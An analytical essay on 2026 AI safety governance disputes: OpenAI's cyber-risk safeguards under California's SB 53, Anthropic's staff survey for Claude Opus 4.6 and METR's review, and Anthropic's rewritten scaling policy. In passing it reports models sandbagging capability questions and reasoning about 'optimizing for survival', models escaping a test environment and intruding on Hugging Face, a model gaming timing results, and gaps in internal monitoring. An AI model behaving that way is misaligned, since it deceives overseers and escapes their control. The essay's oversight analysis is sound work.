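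OpenAI might have met the stricter requirement by arguing that the model was well behaved, which its framework also allows. It had been reviewing internal use of its coding models for five months and saw signs of a low tendency towards misalignment. But the reviews took place after the model had acted, and OpenAI conceded that they did not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report on internal use. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, also found low rates of covert behaviour, but warned that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose when answering questions about its abilities. It documented cases where the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo saw this on subjects such as biology and chemistry, not on tests of autonomy, but it is a reason to be wary of low scores from this model.

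### Safeguards that need two findings

If a costly safeguard is required only when a model has two capabilities, a company can openly declare that its model has the first, dangerous one and still avoid the safeguard. It can test the second poorly or define it so narrowly that few models qualify. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the second capability was long-range autonomy. OpenAI defined it, chose the proxies for it, set no public cutoff and had its own committee confirm the result.

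How a company treats inconclusive results can greatly affect how often it applies the safeguard. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has both capabilities. The hacking test flags it 90% of the time. The autonomy test finds autonomy 40% of the time, wrongly rules it out 10% of the time and is inconclusive the other 50%. If errors on the two tests are independent, a company that requires both a hacking flag and a positive finding of autonomy applies the safeguard in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases. If it also applies the safeguard to flagged models when the autonomy test is inconclusive, the rate rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

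The second rule imposes more unnecessary safeguards because it applies them even when the autonomy test is inconclusive. Suppose a model is good at hacking but has no long-range autonomy, and the test wrongly finds autonomy 5% of the time, correctly rules it out 45% of the time and is inconclusive the other 50%. The first rule would impose an unnecessary safeguard in 5% of cases, and the second in 55%. Requiring autonomy as well as hacking ability can therefore be a sensible way to avoid waste. But because the first rule requires a positive finding, a company saves money by leaving its autonomy test inconclusive. Under the second rule, a better test could save it money, because convincingly ruling out autonomy would spare it the safeguard.

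### OpenAI's reply and the official response

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI responded to the complaint by saying it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and other safety laws, and that the model had been through its full testing and governance process. On autonomy, the Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked it, because an earlier and less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair objection to a claim that OpenAI had ruled autonomy out, but it is weaker as evidence that the model had it, because leading a benchmark means only that other models did worse.

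The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies write their own plans and change them when necessary. OpenAI could have added the words "with long-range autonomy" to its table in January, and critics could then have debated whether the new rule was wise. Instead, OpenAI explained the intended meaning in the report for the first model it affected, so the explanation looked like an excuse, whether or not it was one.

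A violation could lead to fines in the millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. That refusal is not evidence for or against the complaint.

### What changed afterwards

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its official framework under the California law. The framework's second level for cyber risk closely matches the old definition of High, but OpenAI attached no requirement to it for misalignment safeguards when using such a model internally. The document covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. It has a separate scale for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. The second level on that scale also depends on two findings, that a model roughly matches a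 human expert on complex, sustained tasks and that it reliably evades detection.

A complaint like the Midas Project's would now have less text to cite. OpenAI kept the earlier policy, however. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The change makes it less clear which of those practices California could enforce.

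The dispute revived in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and a stronger unreleased one. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI told Nolan it was conducting a thorough review and would publish what it learned.

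The incident involved newer models, so it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. It does raise the question of whether the newer models needed misalignment safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading, which requires them for a High model with that ability. OpenAI could still argue that running a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", another phrase the framework leaves undefined. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It extended the monitoring and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

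State attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI that month about the July incident, not the February complaint. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

### What the record leaves open about motive

OpenAI stood to benefit from its interpretation because stronger internal safeguards could have slowed its researchers' use of a new coding model. The internal monitoring it expanded in August also proved expensive. The misuse safeguards had taken months of work too, but OpenAI could base the monitoring for them on the system it had built for biology.

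OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) shows that by 10 December, eight weeks before the release, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High and had noticed that its models could work on their own for longer. Yet in February it wrote that it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous.

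An oversight would explain this just as well as a deliberate choice would. OpenAI itself published much of the evidence against it, including the weakness of its autonomy tests and the limits of its monitoring. A company trying to hide a missed safeguard would probably have disclosed less, although critics were bound to check the framework once OpenAI called the model High. Nothing published shows what the drafters meant in 2025, or whether anyone at OpenAI considered the cost of the safeguards when deciding how to read the table. Early drafts of the table and the Safety Advisory Group's notes on the release could show whether OpenAI chose its reading before or after it saw the test results.

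## The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lacked a good test of whether a model can work by itself. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same week as GPT-5.3-Codex, did so well that it saturated most of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below its threshold for automated research, mainly because of a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

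### The threshold and the saturated tests

A model would cross the threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company considered this a very high bar, because a model that can do most short tasks may still be unable to run a project for weeks. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 protection for the weights, which was already in place. It would also have needed to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

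Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that complying with its policy wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement of the model's ability. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, days after the release. K in the earlier inequality was therefore small, because declaring the threshold crossed might have delayed the launch until the document was ready but would have added little other cost.

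These were some of the tests that Anthropic had been using to rule the capability out:

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300× (about 40 hours of expert work) | 190× with the standard scaffold, 427× with an experimental one |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Suite of scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 66% |
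| Forecasting error, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |

Zvi Mowshowitz thought these results were still informative. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that a model slightly over some limits and short of others is probably close to the threshold but not past it.

The first row shows a large elicitation gap. A new scaffold more than doubled the model's score, so Anthropic knew its standard set-up could miss much of what the model could do. Anthropic called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that the margin to the threshold was unclear. But the policy then in force was the one that had led Anthropic to protect Opus 4, and an unclear margin doesn't meet that policy's standard for a rule-out. In practice, Anthropic came close to precautionary activation, since it wrote the document that crossing the threshold would have required, but it formally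 found that the model had not crossed.

### How Anthropic ran the survey

Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately with METR.

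The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for the level above ASL-3. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling ASL-4 out or in. The key question was in a table, which Anthropic labeled with a question about capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

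Eleven people chose that answer. Three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements, and two thought it already could. Anthropic then contacted those five directly because, it said, several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or thought it had made their own work only slightly faster. Anthropic said that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 of 16.

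The system card for Opus 4.6 includes both the first and final answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, says that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but does not mention that nearly a third had first answered otherwise.

Anthropic had used a stricter procedure for Opus 4.5 three months earlier. It recruited 18 staff, mostly from its heaviest users of Claude for coding, and each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic also decided beforehand that the survey would support a rule-out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its effect on productivity was below 3×.

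For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such rule and deliberately included people who used the model less. It reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Anthropic also acknowledged that it evaluated the model under time pressure, so haste could explain some of the survey's faults.

Opus 4.6 would have passed the old rule without any follow-ups. Only 5 of the 16 staff had first answered that the model could or probably could do the job, and the median productivity gain was 100%, or 2×. Anthropic therefore had little need to change anyone's answer. But the old rule was lenient, since it allowed a rule-out even if nearly half of the staff thought the model could do the job.

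### METR's review

METR reviewed the part of the Risk Report that relied on the survey. Besides the survey questions, Anthropic gave METR summaries of the follow-ups, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research. METR published two versions in May 2026, one on the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. Its ratings were:

| Issue | Rating |
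|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work, and how much better elicitation could add | Significant |
| Anthropic didn't argue for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original version only) |
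| Following up could have pushed staff towards answers implying lower risk | Minor |
| The title, opening line and table label could have had the same effect | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the scaffold | Minor (original version only) |

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different" at first. That may be true, but it didn't make the answer a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one gave no direct answer. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the public report on this point and to add the word "modest".

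METR rated the omission of "modest" as minor, but the word matters a lot for elicitation. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job but was held back by its tools, scaffold and awareness of context, which would take significant effort to fix. Their answers therefore depended on how much effort the question allowed. Anthropic would be the most likely user of an automated AI researcher, and it would have good reason to make far more than modest improvements.

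METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private information also helped, but METR didn't consider it sufficient.

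METR rated no issue "critical", its worst rating, which it reserved for problems likely to change the report's main conclusion. Without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues critical. The ratings therefore reflect how much the faults mattered in May more than how good the survey was in February. Most of the outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it couldn't have justified the release. Such evidence also wouldn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally. METR (2026) had expressed a similar reservation in March about Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, writing that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

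METR was uncertain about one of the Risk Report's main claims, Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic had already replaced the entry-level threshold with one that also covers dramatic acceleration, and the Risk Report quoted the new wording. But the report's case for low risk still depended on the model being unable to fully automate research.

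Mowshowitz suspected that the follow-ups had reminded staff how important it was not to answer yes. METR had no reason to expect that Anthropic had strongly pressured the staff, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR was better informed, so its opinion deserves more weight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it requested no redactions. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

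### What checking only the yeses could hide

The follow-ups were one-sided. Anthropic had a good reason to question inconsistent answers, but it contacted all five people who had given worrying answers and reported no such check on the other eleven. If nearly a third of the participants had misunderstood the question in a way that made the model look more capable, others might have misunderstood it in a way that made the model look less capable, for instance by imagining a senior researcher.

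Suppose each person has a 30% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite of their real view. If 6 of the 16 really think the model can do the job, about 4 of them will say so at first (6 × 0.7 = 4.2), and so will 3 of the other 10 (10 × 0.3). Following up only with the people who said yes removes the 3 mistaken answers and leaves about 4, while following up with everyone finds all 6.

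One-sided follow-up is much less likely to produce a result of zero. That would happen only if everyone who thought the model could do the job had misread the question at first, which has a 30% chance with one such person, 9% with two and under 3% with three. So if the five gave their real views in the follow-ups, Anthropic might have missed one or two such people, but probably not many more.

With the 50% cutoff, the result would still have been 0 of 16 if every participant had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job within three months. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had asked the wrong question, since a 10% chance should be enough to require the safeguards. His argument fits the company's own policy, which called for more than probably ruling the capability out. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and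 called the decision "totally against the spirit" of the original policy.

To make the survey neutral, METR recommended offering an answer option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more participants, neutral wording, and a clear record of how long each person had used the model and what access they had. Anthropic had disclosed that some of this use involved versions earlier than the final one. METR didn't object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but neutral questions would cover what the model can do as readily as what it can't.

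Anthropic could also have set in advance how many yes answers would change its decision, and had someone who didn't know the first answers ask all 16 participants the same follow-up questions. Eleven more short conversations would have taken little effort, unlike rerunning a large test. The company could then report both rounds of answers wherever it cites the result. Participants should also try the best available scaffold before answering. Otherwise they have to guess the result of elicitation that nobody has done, and tests with the experimental scaffold had just shown how large that result could be.

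### Judgement in place of tests

Once the tests are saturated, it makes sense to ask staff, because they see the model work on long, ambiguous projects that are hard to turn into a test. Participants reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage a week's work by itself or change its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic also found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These findings are better evidence about the threshold than another speed test would have been.

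Outsiders can't rerun a survey of a company's staff, and the people who answer have a stake in the company. This could bias their answers in either direction. They may understate the model's ability to avoid a finding that delays a launch, or overstate it because they are too impressed by their own product. In METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers, the participants believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, their answers would have overstated the model's ability.

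Anthropic ran another survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had before. Publishing the unrevised answers was better, but the company shouldn't assume the result of a check it hasn't made, especially since the first such check was one-sided.

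The total was 5 of 18 (28%), compared with 5 of 16 (31%) in the first round for Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview's gains over earlier models were larger than the past trend predicted. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a real change. Staff may also expect more from an entry-level researcher as models take over the simpler parts of the job.

Anthropic now relied less on the survey than on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy and had talked to employees and watched them work. The company admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to outsiders, and published examples of the model's mistakes to illustrate it. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after finishing its optimisation, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky timing, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Readers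 can assess such examples themselves, but Anthropic chose them to show the model's limits, and they don't establish what it could do with a better scaffold. Anthropic answered that several employees had worked on such faults for months, and that it did not expect better elicitation to remove them in general.

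## Anthropic's decision to remove costly triggers from its policy

On 24 February 2026, about three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had tested the model. In version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company no longer promises the most expensive safeguards in earlier versions, or a pause if it can't provide them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave as one reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had put Anthropic's staff under pressure to find that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

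Karnofsky was well placed to know because he had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023 and had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this one. He began pushing for the change a month after joining.

### The pressure that Karnofsky described

The pressure came from two thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. CBRN-4, the higher weapons threshold, covered models that could substantially help state programmes. AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require ASL-4 safeguards. It never fully defined these safeguards, but they would have included protection against theft by governments.

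According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years, and the company could not have been ready by then without something close to a pause. Anthropic could therefore have lost its place among the leading developers by crossing either one. In the earlier invented example, raising K from 60 to 2,000 would make weak testing the better option for the developer even if exposure were certain, because the penalty and the expected harm total only 210.

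Karnofsky wrote that under these conditions Anthropic's risk assessment "was subject to distortive pressures". Staff knew that declaring a model over either threshold could be extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Even a company that admits its model is dangerous can avoid a pause by overrating its safeguards.

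Karnofsky also thought that declaring a threshold crossed would do the public little good. He expected Anthropic to spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that the risk was low or to convince others that it was high. The company had been in that position on biological weapons since it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. He argued that a pause in the grey zone would look like a false alarm, and that competitors would carry on.

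This makes the incentive stronger than a purely commercial one. An employee who cares only about safety would have little reason to understate a result for the sake of revenue. But if that employee believes a high result would trigger a useless pause and let less careful companies take the lead, a low result can start to seem like the responsible one. Karnofsky warned more generally that people who find a safety rule unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter while ignoring its purpose.

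### What he did not claim

Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", and he gave no example of a weakened test or a result explained away. In a comment on his post, the user aysja wrote that the cost of a pause had created pressure to misrepresent the risk. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and compared it to people's reluctance to admit they were wrong. He did not think feeling such pressure showed a failure of governance.

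Karnofsky's testimony is good evidence that the pressure existed, because employees rarely volunteer that something was pushing their company's safety findings in a convenient direction. He did have a reason to emphasise the pressure, since it supported a change he had wanted for a year. Another commenter complained that nobody had mentioned his financial conflict of interest, since he stood to gain, through his wife, if Anthropic sold shares to the public. That is a reason to be careful with his conclusion that Anthropic should not bind itself to pause, but it gives him no obvious motive to invent the pressure.

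Karnofsky's belief that the pressure changed nothing is much weaker evidence. If motivated reasoning works as Kunda described, people doing it would usually find their own judgements reasonable. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 against the higher weapons threshold included choices that fit Karnofsky's description, such as preferring an average score to a much higher best-of-30 score, though each had a defensible technical reason. Outsiders can't tell from the published results whether the burden of crossing the threshold influenced any of these choices, and Karnofsky may not be able to tell either.

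He is also nearly the only source for this account. In its official announcement, Anthropic didn't mention any pressure on its own assessments and gave three other reasons for the rewrite: test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training, as Futurism reported.

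### What version 3 changed

Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It calls the latter "industry-wide recommendations" and does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. These recommendations include most of the expensive safeguards.

| Capability | Old policy | Anthropic's own plan now | Recommended for the whole industry |
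|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams can't misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with far more destructive weapons | ASL-4 expected | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Protection that well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat |
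| Doing the job of an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | Threshold removed | None specific to this level |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case | Ambitious security research, close monitoring of internal work, tests of the model's behaviour, and externally reviewed reports | Protection against top-tier states and against the company's own insiders, including its chief executive |

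Anthropic defines the last capability as compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It had already used that measure for AI R&D-5.

Anthropic gave up its promise of stronger protections later but, as GovAI points out, did not lower any it already had. It also kept two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), noted that neither promise covers the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safety measures.

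Anthropic replaced the old promises with two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of its released models and of any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for sabotage. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on these goals but does not consider them hard commitments.

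Karnofsky's testimony doesn't explain why Anthropic had to remove the entry-level-researcher threshold, since crossing it already placed little burden on the company. Part of the duty to write an affirmative case remains under a new category, high-stakes sabotage. Every Risk Report must now cover the chance that a model could secretly undermine the company's work, such as by interfering with the training of its successor. This gives staff less reason to underrate a model, since they have to write the report whatever the test results. Anthropic could have made other safeguards independent of test results in the same way.

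### The case for a cheaper threshold

The argument for the change starts from the claim that a costly trigger biases the assessment. Karnofsky's account supports this claim, as does the evidence that auditors in Gujarat reported more accurately once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. Neither shows how large the bias was at Anthropic.

Honesty is easier when reaching a trigger has less severe consequences. Karnofsky expected that under the old policy, staff writing Risk Reports would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. With no pause at stake, they can just describe the risk. Even Mowshowitz, who dislikes much of the new policy, agreed that reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they can't block a release.

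Some evidence for this comes from biology. Once Anthropic had built its ASL-3 safeguards, it readily treated new models as capable enough to need them. But those models were also more capable, so their test results might have led Anthropic to the same decision whatever the safeguards cost.

Removing the triggers reduces the consequences of a finding but doesn't eliminate them. A company that announced its model could dramatically accelerate AI research would attract regulators and alarm some customers, whatever its own policy required. Milder consequences also don't guarantee candour. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published with version 3 of the policy, left out the five worrying answers that staff initially gave about Opus 4.6.

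Version 3.0 also has a weaker rule on elicitation. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that researchers with realistic resources could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. It had to test versions without safety training and do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises only to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. If the argument for a less burdensome trigger is right, staff now have less reason to test weakly, but if they still do, outsiders have fewer specific requirements to cite.

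Finally, Karnofsky argues that public reports can create some of the pressure that used to come from the threat of a pause. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report on how its safeguards worked. Since then, he says, when staff have discussed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks this discourages bad changes without forbidding good ones. He also expects missed Roadmap goals to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews.

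He accepts that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training, but argues that people try harder when the target is within reach, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. The jailbreak protections required by ASL-3 were difficult but possible, and Anthropic built them. When staff began preparing for ASL-4, the goals seemed so remote that they had to choose between long shots and ordinary improvements, and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

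These examples are about safeguards, however, and a policy can motivate staff to build safeguards without motivating them to look hard for dangerous capabilities. In their analysis of product risks, Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose can discourage firms from investigating unless they also have a duty to investigate. The only duty to investigate in Anthropic's new policy is its promise of "significant effort", and the company itself judges whether it has kept that promise.

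### Whether removing the cost removes the protection

Aysja objected that Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson. If staff felt pressure to understate the risk because a pause would hurt the company, that was a reason to doubt whether the company could govern itself, yet Anthropic responded by committing to less. The new policy gives Anthropic less reason to pretend that a model is safe, but also leaves it free to release an unsafe one. Aysja expected the conflict between commercial success and safety to grow as models improved.

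Several critics found very little that would now stop a dangerous release. Mowshowitz called the lack of a gate before release the most important gap. He credited Yoav Tzfati with pointing out that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can proceed regardless of a Risk Report's findings. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, only if their decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous.

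A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that under a costly trigger, a company admits that a model is dangerous in 30% of the cases where it is, and the resulting pause prevents 80% of the expected harm. Under a less costly trigger, the company admits the danger in 90% of those cases, but the milder safeguards prevent only 20% of the harm.

- The cheap trigger prevents 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the harm overall.
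- The costly trigger prevents 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, if the company always pauses as promised.

The costly trigger is better in this example only if the company keeps its promise more than three-quarters of the time. If a pause prevented only half of the harm, the costly trigger would be worse even if the company always paused, since 0.3 × 0.5 is 15%.

Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. He also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could motivate its competitors and help them raise money. He replied to aysja that a stricter commitment is not necessarily less reckless. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them in advance.

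GovAI reached a similar conclusion after a "rather negative" first reaction. It considered three options for Anthropic. The company could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which GovAI preferred. GovAI thought the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its own model added little risk, even when that was false.

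That criticism also applies to version 3. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that other companies' models already impose most of the risk. To do so, it must now describe its competitors' models, explain the benefits of going ahead and get the board's approval. These steps add work, but Anthropic still has an incentive to make the argument, and outsiders will find it hard to check a claim about how little risk one more model adds.

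GovAI saw the end of the pause commitment as a loss. Pausing would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved others to act. A report admitting unacceptable risk would not have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. If Karnofsky is right about the grey zone, even a pause might have persuaded few people. Nobody has tested either prediction, because no leading company has paused for long under such a policy.

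### Loosening a rule before it binds

Critics also complained that Anthropic had changed its promise as the time to keep it approached. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky describes the commitment to pause as only implied. But Mowshowitz's first post on the new policy quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling an earlier critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky posted, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy required at the time, which did not rule out a later change.

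The timing looks suspicious, though part of the suspicion has a good answer. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold about three weeks after describing its latest conclusion that a model had not crossed it as more tenuous than any before, and in 2025 it had narrowed a security standard eight days before first applying it. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the broader rewrite since February 2025, long before anyone tested Opus 4.6, and crossing the entry-level threshold would have placed little burden on Anthropic. When Anthropic announced that it would not accept the consequences of the larger thresholds, it did not yet have a model that triggered them. Mowshowitz considers this a broken promise but still thought it more honest than quietly changing the rule just before a release.

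Habryka similarly thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for making promises it would not keep. Karnofsky replied to critics that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He said "revise anytime" was an unfair description because this revision had taken a year of effort.

If a company can rewrite its policy, crossing a threshold need never hurt it more than the lost trust and bad publicity from a rewrite would. The required pause was therefore less of a threat to Anthropic than the policy's text suggested, unless staff believed the company would never change the policy. Karnofsky's account suggests that many did treat it as close to binding. Now that staff have seen Anthropic withdraw such a commitment, a future one should put less pressure on them to under-elicit capabilities,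 but it should also provide less protection.

The law limits this freedom a little. One commenter pointed out that under the European Union's code of practice, companies should proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Anthropic can't remove that condition by editing its own policy. But Anthropic still decides whether the risks are acceptable, so the outcome depends on the quality of its tests.

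### Who checks the reports

GovAI thinks Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly compensate for the lost commitments, especially because the reports cover internal models. GovAI's main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A company that no longer fears having to pause may report its results more honestly, but readers still can't tell whether it tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

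Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that meets the new AI research threshold. Its own leaders decide whether each condition applies. The redaction condition creates a fairly good incentive, because Anthropic can avoid the review by publishing more. The threshold condition gives the company a small new reason not to find that a model is highly capable, although a review is far less burdensome than a pause would have been.

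Karnofsky said the requirement for external review comes late because such review is high-stakes and experimental. He argued that an unfair reviewer could do great damage and that Anthropic would struggle to respond publicly without revealing secrets. Qualified reviewers with no ties to the company are also hard to find, since many of its employees know, or might fund, the organisations that could do the work. He said Anthropic still wanted regular reviews as soon as possible. METR's examination of the first Risk Report was a pilot covering one of four threats. It found an unsupported "no" in the survey count, which is evidence that external review works and that Anthropic's self-assessment needed it.

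GovAI suggested some inexpensive ways to make the policy firmer, such as minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals and board approval for releasing any model above a certain capability level. A staffing promise would be especially useful against under-elicitation if it covered the testing teams, because Anthropic would have to keep the same number of people on them whether their results were reassuring or alarming. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, reaching version 3.4.

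## Anthropic's twofold acceleration threshold

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, changed the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one figure in the unpublished version of that report works out to 1.97. On 10 November, the company declared that it had met the threshold.

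### What has to double

Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
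- Automated research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
- The trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. In February the baseline was the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The new baseline is probably harder to double, because the fastest period is normally faster than the average. Anthropic also decided in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

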